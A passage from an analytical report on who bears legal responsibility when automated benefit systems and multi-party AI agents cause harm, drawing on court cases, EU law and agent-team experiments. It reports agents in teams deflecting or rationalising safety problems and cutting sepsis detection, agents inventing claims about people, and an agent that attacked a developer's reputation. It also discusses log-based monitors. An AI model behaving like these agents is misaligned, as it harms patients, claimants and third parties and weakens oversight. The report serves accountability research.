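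The case is now about whether the applicants can sue together. In May 2025 the court provisionally let people join a collective action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse to certify the wider classes the applicants want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday pointed out that two companies had built the three disputed features, and that each customer switches them on and configures them for itself. More than 11,500 organisations use its software.

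Workday now cites the number of parties as a reason to reject a group lawsuit. Differences between claimants had already prevented a class action in *Cahoo*. If Lin agrees with Workday, the company's direct liability may be of little use to an applicant who cannot afford to sue alone. The rulings so far allow the applicants to bring their claims but do not decide whether the software discriminated.

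Mobley's argument works because discrimination statutes extend an employer's duties to its agents. Most benefits laws have no equivalent rule for software vendors, so a person with a false benefit debt could not simply make the same argument. The claimants in *Cahoo* had to bring a constitutional claim and prove that the vendors were closely entwined with the state. Mobley's argument would apply more easily to an AI agent that screens applicants for an employer, because the company running the agent would be doing the same delegated job.

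### Dividing the duties in advance

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. Some fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and puts its own name on it. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits and whether to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

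| Party | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Provider | Manage risks, check the training data, document and test the system, make it record events, and design it so that people can oversee it |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the input data it controls, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Component supplier | Agree in writing to give the provider the information, technical access and help it needs |

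A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one. This can apply to agencies that buy a commercial product and have it rebuilt around their own rules. Public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before they first use it, and people affected by its decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role.

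These duties would address several failures in the government cases. HMRC had no one in overall charge of its child benefit scheme, whereas the Act would require a deployer to name competent people to oversee a high-risk system. In Michigan, no one was clearly responsible for checking that the whole process was lawful. Under the Act, the provider would have to assess and document the system before the agency could use it.

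But the Act would probably not have covered either case, even if Britain and Michigan had been in the EU. Its definition of AI, like California's, depends on inference and is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules written by people. The averaging in Robodebt, the logic trees in MiDAS and a comparison of travel records all appear to follow such rules. The self-learning Dutch model is the most likely to be covered. A government could therefore avoid the Act's strictest duties by using a cruder program that does just as much harm.

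The duties for benefit systems are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year through the Digital Omnibus package. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as machinery. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems they were already using, unless someone significantly changes the design earlier.

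AI agents fit the scheme less well. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* distinguishes the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses. The agent may bring in other AI systems while it works. A provider and a component supplier need to know about each other before they can make a written agreement, but an agent may pick a tool its provider has never heard of.

An agent like the one that attacked Shambaugh might fall outside most of the Act. Writing code and blogging are not high-risk uses. A person who runs an agent for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act, and free and open-source systems such as OpenClaw are largely exempt unless someone uses them in a way the Act specifically regulates. The company that trained the underlying model would still have duties, including giving technical information to businesses that build on the model.

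The Act also gives victims no right to compensation. Regulators can fine a company that breaches it, but each member state decides to what extent regulators can fine its public bodies. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Recovering the whole loss from one manufacturer

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, governs compensation for damage caused by defective products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes certain kinds of damage, even if the manufacturer was not careless.

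Suppose a family buys an AI agent to organise its computer files. The agent deletes years of photographs because of a fault in a component that the agent's manufacturer bought from another company. Recovering the photographs will cost €3,000. If both companies are liable, their liability is joint and several, so the family can demand the full €3,000 from either. Whichever company pays can then seek a contribution from the other.

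The directive also helps claimants prove their case. If they present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts must also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Manufacturers can rebut any of these presumptions.

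Most people with false benefit debts could not use these rules, which would otherwise be very useful to them. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. Its recitals, which explain how to interpret the rules, state that purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability. A woman who pays €5,000 she does not owe has suffered a purely financial loss.

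She might have a claim if the false debt caused a recognised psychiatric illness. The directive would then cover material losses that resulted from the illness, such as lost wages, but still not the debt. She would also have to persuade a court that software which miscalculates benefits fails to provide the safety people are entitled to expect, which is harder to argue than it is for a machine that injures its user.

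The GDPR offers another route for some financial losses, because people can claim compensation for material or non-material damage from an organisation that broke the data protection rules. If several organisations took part in the same unlawful processing and are responsible for the damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. This route fits cases such as the Dutch tax service's misuse of nationality data, but not a debt that an agency calculated from lawful data under a bad rule.

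The directive would help victims of AI agents only for certain kinds of harm, which may include deleting a stranger's photographs but do not include damaging a stranger's reputation. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption could protect OpenClaw's volunteer contributors, but not a company that builds the program into a product it sells.

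Britain is considering similar changes. Its present law, from 1987, covers personal injury and certain property damage. The Law Commission's *Product liability* outlines proposals from October 2026 that would extend the law to software and AI and add liability for businesses such as online marketplaces. They would also let courts presume a defect when the evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain. The main proposals would add compensation for lost data and a new framework for psychiatric harm, but would not cover purely financial loss. The Law Commission is taking comments until 14 January 2027.

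### Who has to prove that the computer was wrong

English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly when it produced a record unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the machine had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement after the Law Commission advised that it served no useful purpose.

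The change took effect as the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran. Horizon showed shortfalls in the accounts of local branches, and the Post Office accused the sub-postmasters who ran them of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office, which had deployed the system and was the alleged victim, brought most of these prosecutions itself.

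A sub-postmaster could in theory rebut the presumption by showing that Horizon was unreliable, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs and records of known faults. Without them, a defendant could say only that the figures must be wrong, which a guilty person would also say. The rule thus assumed that defendants could see evidence beyond their accountability horizon.

In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, Justice Peter Fraser found that Horizon had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to properly investigate and disclose problems with the system. In May 2024 Parliament cancelled most of the remaining convictions by statute.

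The presumption was not the only cause of the wrongful convictions. The Post Office also withheld evidence that the courts needed, and many defendants pleaded guilty under pressure. A different rule of evidence would not have made the Post Office honest, but if it had first had to prove that Horizon was reliable, withholding the fault records would have weakened its own case instead of the defendants'. The EU directive similarly lets courts presume a defect when a manufacturer will not disclose evidence.

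Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat records generated by software, and the presumption was still in place when the consultation closed that April. A general duty to prove reliability could delay cases that depend on ordinary digital evidence such as text messages, so the ministry proposed to concentrate on evidence that software generates.

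A change limited to criminal courts would not cover a dispute over a benefit debt in a tribunal. Proof that the computer was working properly would not have exposed the flaw in Robodebt either, because the program did what its designers intended. Claimants needed the agency to prove with payslips or bank statements that the debt was real. In a case involving an AI agent, a court would similarly need to know what the agent did, what instructions it had and which other systems it used.

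### Whether ordinary liability law can cope

Victims of AI agents can also sue for wrongful injuries under ordinary tort law, without a special AI statute. Legal scholars disagree about how well this will work. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI mostly resembles traditional products and that tort law needs targeted changes, not an overhaul.

Herbosch argues that courts can handle cases where nobody can show why an AI system produced a harmful result, a common objection, because they have already developed ways to deal with similar uncertainty in medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment. Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, this would usually help claimants, because a manufacturer is liable for such defects however careful it was, whereas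 a claim about a bad design often requires proof that a reasonable alternative existed.

Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, thinks both existing law and much of the debate assume a single AI system with an identifiable developer. Suppose company X's agent receives a request and passes part of it to company Y's agent, which calls on a third agent from company Z, and the way the three interact causes harm. No person chose that combination. Srinivasan sees problems with three established ways of assigning liability.

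Product liability law can distinguish between the maker of a component and the company that assembles the product. Here X's agent assembled the product while running, and X may never have known that Z's agent existed. The rule that makes an employer liable for an employee's acts requires someone who authorised the work, but no person authorised the last two steps. Joint liability could cover all three companies, but a court needs a record of what passed between the agents to determine what each company contributed.

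The two arguments conflict less than they first appear to, because Herbosch's comparison with medicine concerns uncertainty about what would have happened without the mistake, while Srinivasan is concerned with not knowing who took part. A patient generally knows which hospital to sue and can ask for the medical records, but someone harmed by several agents may have neither a defendant's name nor any records. Ordinary law may therefore work for an opaque agent run by one known company and still fail when several unknown companies are involved.

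AB 316 applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, so when three companies' systems interact, it could bar all three from blaming the AI. Srinivasan is therefore less convincing when she writes that the law does not specify which company loses that defence. The law's real gap is that it lets each company point to the fault of the other two but has no rule for dividing the loss.

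Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a standard way to verify agents' identities and a log of every handoff between agents, showing the instructions, the output and each agent's developer. Technical standards for both are already under development. Legislators would also have to choose whether to allocate the loss through joint and several liability, shares based on fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The presumption would give the victim an obvious defendant, but it could be unfair to a developer whose agent chose a reputable service that then failed.

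None of this would do much for people with false benefit debts. Negligence law in England and the United States restricts claims for purely financial loss, and people who sue a government can face immunities and short deadlines, as they did in Michigan.

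## What the cases predict for AI agents run by several parties

Governments have started to use AI agents in public services. *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) points to Ukraine's Diia.AI, which carries out government services through a chat interface, and to projects in Abu Dhabi and Estonia. Most organisations still keep agents under close control. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports on interviews for the OECD with 25 organisations in 11 countries, none of which said they gave agents unrestricted autonomy. Many make an agent stop at set points until a person approves the next step, and they mainly use agents where mistakes are limited or reversible.

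A benefits office could decide that stopping a payment meets that test because it can pay the arrears later, even though paying them would not undo an eviction. The six government cases suggest four predictions about what would happen if such an office relied on agents from several companies.

### One false employment record

In an invented example, a warehouse worker loses his job in March and claims a benefit from April. His employer stops paying him but never enters a leaving date in its payroll file, and a data broker buys that file.

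In June the benefits office checks everyone who claims to be out of work. It uses a vendor's coordinating agent, which splits a job into parts and hands some of them to other agents. The coordinating agent runs on another company's AI model. It looks for a source of employment records and picks the broker's agent, which finds no leaving date and answers "employed". The coordinating agent proposes to suspend the man's benefit, a caseworker approves, and the payments stop.

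| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Former employer | That the man has left | Only the error in its own payroll file |
| Data broker | The date of his last payslip | Its agent's answer, until the agent sends it |
| Model developer | Requests to the model, if it runs on the developer's servers | The vendor's access to the model |
| Vendor | The coordinating agent's instructions and messages | The agent, or any type of proposal it makes |
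| Benefits office | The man's claim and the number of suspensions | Any suspension, or the whole project |
| Caseworker | The man's name and the words "employment confirmed" | One suspension at a time |
| Claimant | A letter | Nothing until someone hears his appeal |

The office has the most power to prevent the mistake, and the broker has some of the best evidence of it. The broker's agent could have sent the date of the last payslip with its answer, but the coordinating agent did not request it.

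### Whoever knows of the fault will be unable to stop the action

Lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services knew in 2014 that income averaging had no legal basis. Sandra Palmen told her managers in the Dutch tax service that the service had acted unlawfully. The consultancy CSG advised Michigan to have a person review each decision. The lawyers, Palmen and CSG all lacked the authority to stop the systems.

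Two cases fit this pattern less well, because HMRC knew that travel data were weak evidence and could have kept its payroll check, and the examiner in Detroit could have withheld the match. The cases therefore show that people who knew of a problem often lacked the authority to act on it, but not that the deploying organisation was usually unaware of it. With agents, more of the crucial knowledge will probably lie outside the deployer, because each company's agent works from its own records. The Australian Government (2026) warns of failures between agents "that no single organisation's controls can reach".

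*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator serving everybody who shared a resource with teams in which each person had their own agent. The 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. Teams produced worse results for the group in all four settings, even when the agents could message each other.

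The group bookings show that an agent can act without information that another agent has already sent it. One user in each scenario made a special request, such as paying more than an equal share. In 94 to 99 per cent of the completed team bookings, depending on the model, the agent that made the booking had been sent the request, but the request was in the text the agent was working from in only 47 to 67 per cent. When the request was missing from that text, the booking was much less likely to meet it.

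The clinic results support the prediction less clearly. Urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, and in some scenarios the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. When teams running Claude Opus 5 failed to book a patient in time in those scenarios, some agent had all the relevant facts in 80 per cent of cases. In 57 per cent, the agent handling the patient had all the facts when it took its last action and still did not make the booking. This pattern looks more like the HMRC case than like a party beyond the accountability horizon.

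If investigations of harmful agent decisions mostly find that the party that acted already had the disproving facts, this prediction is wrong.

### Contracts will push losses towards the office and the claimant

Suppose outdated payroll files cause 2,000 wrongful suspensions, and each costs the office $300 in staff time to correct, for a total of $600,000. If the vendor's contract limits its liability to $100,000 and the broker sells its data without a guarantee, the office bears the other $500,000. This calculation excludes the claimants' overdraft charges and late fees, because the claimants are not parties to either contract.

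Governments paid nearly all the compensation in the six cases, but most of those payments had little to do with contract terms. The best support comes from Medicaid, where repairing a fault in Kentucky's Deloitte-run system cost more than half a million dollars in public funds while applicants waited ten months.

Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* why companies that supply agents may resist liability. A supplier cannot foresee every way its customers will use an agent, so it does not want to accept a risk it cannot measure. But customers may be unable to detect a defect or change how the agent works, so a contract that leaves them with the loss may put it on a party that could not have prevented the harm. Gabison and Xian think that suppliers and users will need contracts to divide losses, and that legislators and courts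 must first clarify each side's rights.

There is little direct evidence from agents. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, but OpenClaw is free, and a government that pays millions for a system can negotiate over liability. Not every office will have help negotiating. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), only 21 of 36 member countries provide central support for buying AI.

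The prediction is wrong if vendors and brokers routinely agree to cover the full cost of wrongful decisions and then pay it, or if claimants can recover their losses directly from those companies, whatever the contracts say.

### The caseworker will take the blame

This prediction has the weakest support in the earlier cases. Detroit's police chief did blame the detective for Robert Williams's arrest. But the two officials found to have acted corruptly over Robodebt were senior, and no frontline worker is known to have been punished in any of the six cases. Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether advice from an AI system makes a human decision-maker seem less responsible.

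People who approve agents' proposals can expect more blame in future because organisations now present human approval as a main safeguard. If the coordinating agent proposes 300 suspensions a day, a caseworker with seven and a half working hours has 90 seconds for each. The record will include her approval of the warehouse worker's suspension but, unless somebody designed it to record more, will omit the fact that her screen left out the date of his last payslip.

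Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, makes the related point that a log can record that a person overrode an automated decision, but cannot by itself show whether the person exercised real judgement or only completed a formality. The office could collect better evidence by recording what the caseworker saw, how long she spent on each case and how often she disagreed with the system. If she rejected none of several thousand proposals, her managers would have good reason to doubt that the review was working.

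The prediction is wrong if inquiries usually blame the people who designed the review, set the caseload and chose what the screen showed, rather than the reviewer.

### Correction will depend on whether one party owns the whole process

HMRC restored 5,327 families' payments within weeks of noticing its mistake, because it controlled both the suspensions and the payroll records that showed they were wrong. In Michigan's Medicaid programme, the state and Deloitte share the work, and a lawyer for disabled applicants could not get a meeting about the underlying problem. But control by a single agency does not guarantee that errors will be corrected. Human Services ran Robodebt from start to finish and defended it for years.

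Few organisations that work with agents seem to assess the whole system. In *Governing agentic AI*, Russo and Choi (2026) examined reports that 31 organisations had submitted under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. Of the 26 that build or deploy agents, 20 described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessing the model together with its tools, data, connected systems and surroundings.

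The best evidence on ownership comes from an experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) that compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same task, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. A project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. In the basic version of the team, the coders could not message one another.

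One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 patients, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

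Teams usually sacrificed more safety than a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five and one for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at three points, and between 12 and 17 points for the other models. A model's safety record when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

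To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. It also recorded whether agents had "deflected" the problem by saying another agent should fix it, or "rationalized" it by arguing that it needed no fix. Agents in teams tested less, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix what they found.

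These differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but only 16 per cent on the news task, where the result could be due to chance. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the agents' behaviour, so even the sepsis figure does not prove that less checking caused the harm.

They then tried to improve the teams. The table shows the gain in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points, averaged across the five models.

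| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Combining a lead with a written specification worked most reliably. On the news task, the lead alone produced only a small gain, which could be due to chance. The group chat raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 54 points but slightly lowered Opus 4.6's. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, and on the sepsis task neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

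That last result is close to Thompson's argument for naming an overseer in advance. But a higher score on these tasks also meant higher costs or fewer readers, so it reflects a more cautious choice, not a program that is better in every respect. The study covers only Claude models and received support from an Anthropic programme.

Paliskara and colleagues found a similar problem when agents shared a computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Adding a lead improved the Claude teams' results at every size.

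Having a lead did not help with the group bookings. In reruns of failed bookings, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 47 per cent of cases when only a lead could complete the booking, compared with 46 per cent when nothing changed. Blocking the booking until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73 per cent. A lead is most useful when nobody is setting priorities, but a simple technical rule can do more when the problem is an unread message.

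In the warehouse worker's case, the prediction implies that a named official at the office should be able to pause all suspensions based on the broker's answers, demand the underlying records and restore payments. The prediction is wrong if services with such an official correct their mistakes no faster than services without one.

### Why diffusion among agents differs from diffusion among organisations

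Srinivasan and colleagues measured whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. Diffused responsibility among agencies and companies, by contrast, concerns who has to answer for the harm afterward. An agent has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose. Holmstrom argued that team members skimp on checks because each bears only part of the loss, but that explanation does not apply to an agent either.

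The reasons also differ. A company may pass a problem on to protect itself, while the coding agents were staying within their assigned tasks. The researchers consider this sensible in itself, since models learn to follow instructions closely and an agent that exceeds them can also cause harm. The agents' operator could change this behaviour by rewriting a few instructions, but a government may have to renegotiate a contract or change the law to get a vendor to behave differently.

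The two kinds of diffusion can therefore occur separately. If the vendor in the invented case ran nine agents that all ignored a fault, only one company would have been operating them. The vendor's and the broker's agents could also check each other's work carefully while the contracts left neither company liable for any mistakes they missed.

The experimental remedy is also harder to apply between companies. The safety lead could edit every file because one research team controlled the whole project. In the invented case, nobody can rewrite both the coordinating agent and the broker's agent. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that shared workspaces may have no lead. The benefits office can partly apply the remedy by refusing to act on an answer without the date of the last payslip.

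### Speed, unfamiliar partners and better records

The government cases are an imperfect guide because agents can act much faster than officials. HMRC took three months to suspend 23,794 families' payments. Twenty copies of an agent, each spending one minute on a case, could do the same in about 20 hours. Weekly meetings like those HMRC planned would come too late, and so would most complaints. An office could limit the damage by capping the number of suspensions per day until it knows how many were wrong.

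Many governments also lack other ways to notice mistakes. In the OECD survey, which mostly covers 2023 and 2024, 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government. Only 14 required a risk assessment before deployment, 11 audited systems afterwards and eight had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain.

Agents can also choose partners while they work. Human Services knew that its income data came from the tax office, but the benefits office in the example may not know that the broker's agent was involved. In American law, according to Gabison and Xian, a person or company that carelessly chooses an agent may be liable for negligent selection. When that agent picks other agents, a claim is more likely to rest on negligent supervision. If the benefits office let the coordinating agent use any source it found, the office could not defend itself by showing that it had chosen that agent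 carefully.

A partner may also supply a made-up statement that appears in no database. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs in the group-booking tests, Paliskara and colleagues found claims about people that the agent's information did not support. Claude Opus 5, one of the tested models, identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its judgements against those of humans. Still, an office that receives only the answer "employed" cannot tell whether it came from an outdated record or was made up.

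Agents could make responsibility easier to trace in one respect, because their messages and actions can be logged as they happen. Both experiments produced logs that researchers could examine in detail, whereas Robodebt investigators had to reconstruct a meeting from what witnesses remembered years later.

They could do so because each research team ran all its own agents. Solozobov compared four kinds of decision system by how well they supply six kinds of evidence that an investigation needs, such as the information available and the logic applied. Fixed-rule systems naturally supply five of the six, while systems of several agents fully supply none, because the decision and its evidence are spread across the agents. Solozobov analysed designs rather than counting missing logs, but the result fits the invented case, where the vendor's log would contain the word "employed" and the broker's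 would contain the payslip date. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh also showed how easily a person can delete a record that only they hold.

### Turning records into shares of responsibility

One proposed solution is provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from and what each party's components did with it. The legal writer Anita Srinivasan wants such records so that courts can decide who contributed to a harm. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes using them to calculate each party's share of responsibility.

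Their method first asks how much a party raised the chance of harm:

contribution = chance of harm as events happened − chance of harm without that party's part in them

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution if a reasonably informed party in its role could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. This standard prevents a company from escaping responsibility by keeping itself ignorant. The shares add up to 1 when they include a remainder for institutions, such as regulators, that could have closed a gap in the rules but did not.

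Suppose, using invented figures, that the warehouse worker was certain to lose his benefit as events happened. If the broker had sent the payslip date, his chance of losing it would have been 20 per cent, so the broker contributes 0.8. Either the vendor requiring a second source or the office showing caseworkers the underlying record would alone have reduced the chance to 40 per cent, so each contributes 0.6. Another developer's model would have made the same mistake, so the model developer contributes nothing. For simplicity, the remainder for institutions is zero.

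| Party | Contribution | Share if all could foresee the harm | Share if the broker could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | 0.8 | 40% | 0% |
| Vendor | 0.6 | 30% | 50% |
| Benefits office | 0.6 | 30% | 50% |

The broker's share depends heavily on a yes-or-no judgement about what it should have foreseen, which can't be settled from logs alone. Hu and colleagues accept that people must make such judgements and decide how much weight to give to law, ethics and other considerations. They also call the contribution formula a "theoretical anchor", because nobody can directly observe what would have happened without a given party's involvement. Investigators would have to estimate that, for example by replaying the logged events with one component changed.

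The formula also has no set size for the remainder that goes to institutions, so somebody has to choose one before the other shares have definite values. And each additional careless party reduces the others' shares, even if each of them could have prevented the harm alone. Chockler and Halpern's scores avoid this second problem because they do not have to add up to 1.

Suppose the state's own wage file also wrongly listed the man as employed because of an independent error, and either record alone would have led to the suspension. Removing one record would change nothing, so the formula gives both suppliers a contribution of zero. Chockler and Halpern designed their measure for cases like this, and it would give each supplier a score of 1/2.

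Hu and colleagues also tested programs that monitor an agent's log and predict whether its task will fail. On four sets of test tasks, the trained monitors did substantially better than chance before the tasks had finished. This suggests that logs could help someone stop an agent before it fails. But these predictions don't measure how much any one company contributed to a failure.

A provenance record would be useful to the benefits office even without the percentages. It could show that the broker's agent had answered without giving a payslip date, and that the caseworker had approved the suspension without seeing one. The office would still need the man's bank statements or an answer from his former employer to find out whether he had a job. Once it found the mistake, it could use the record to list everyone else whose payments it had stopped on the same kind of answer, and contact them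 before they had to appeal.
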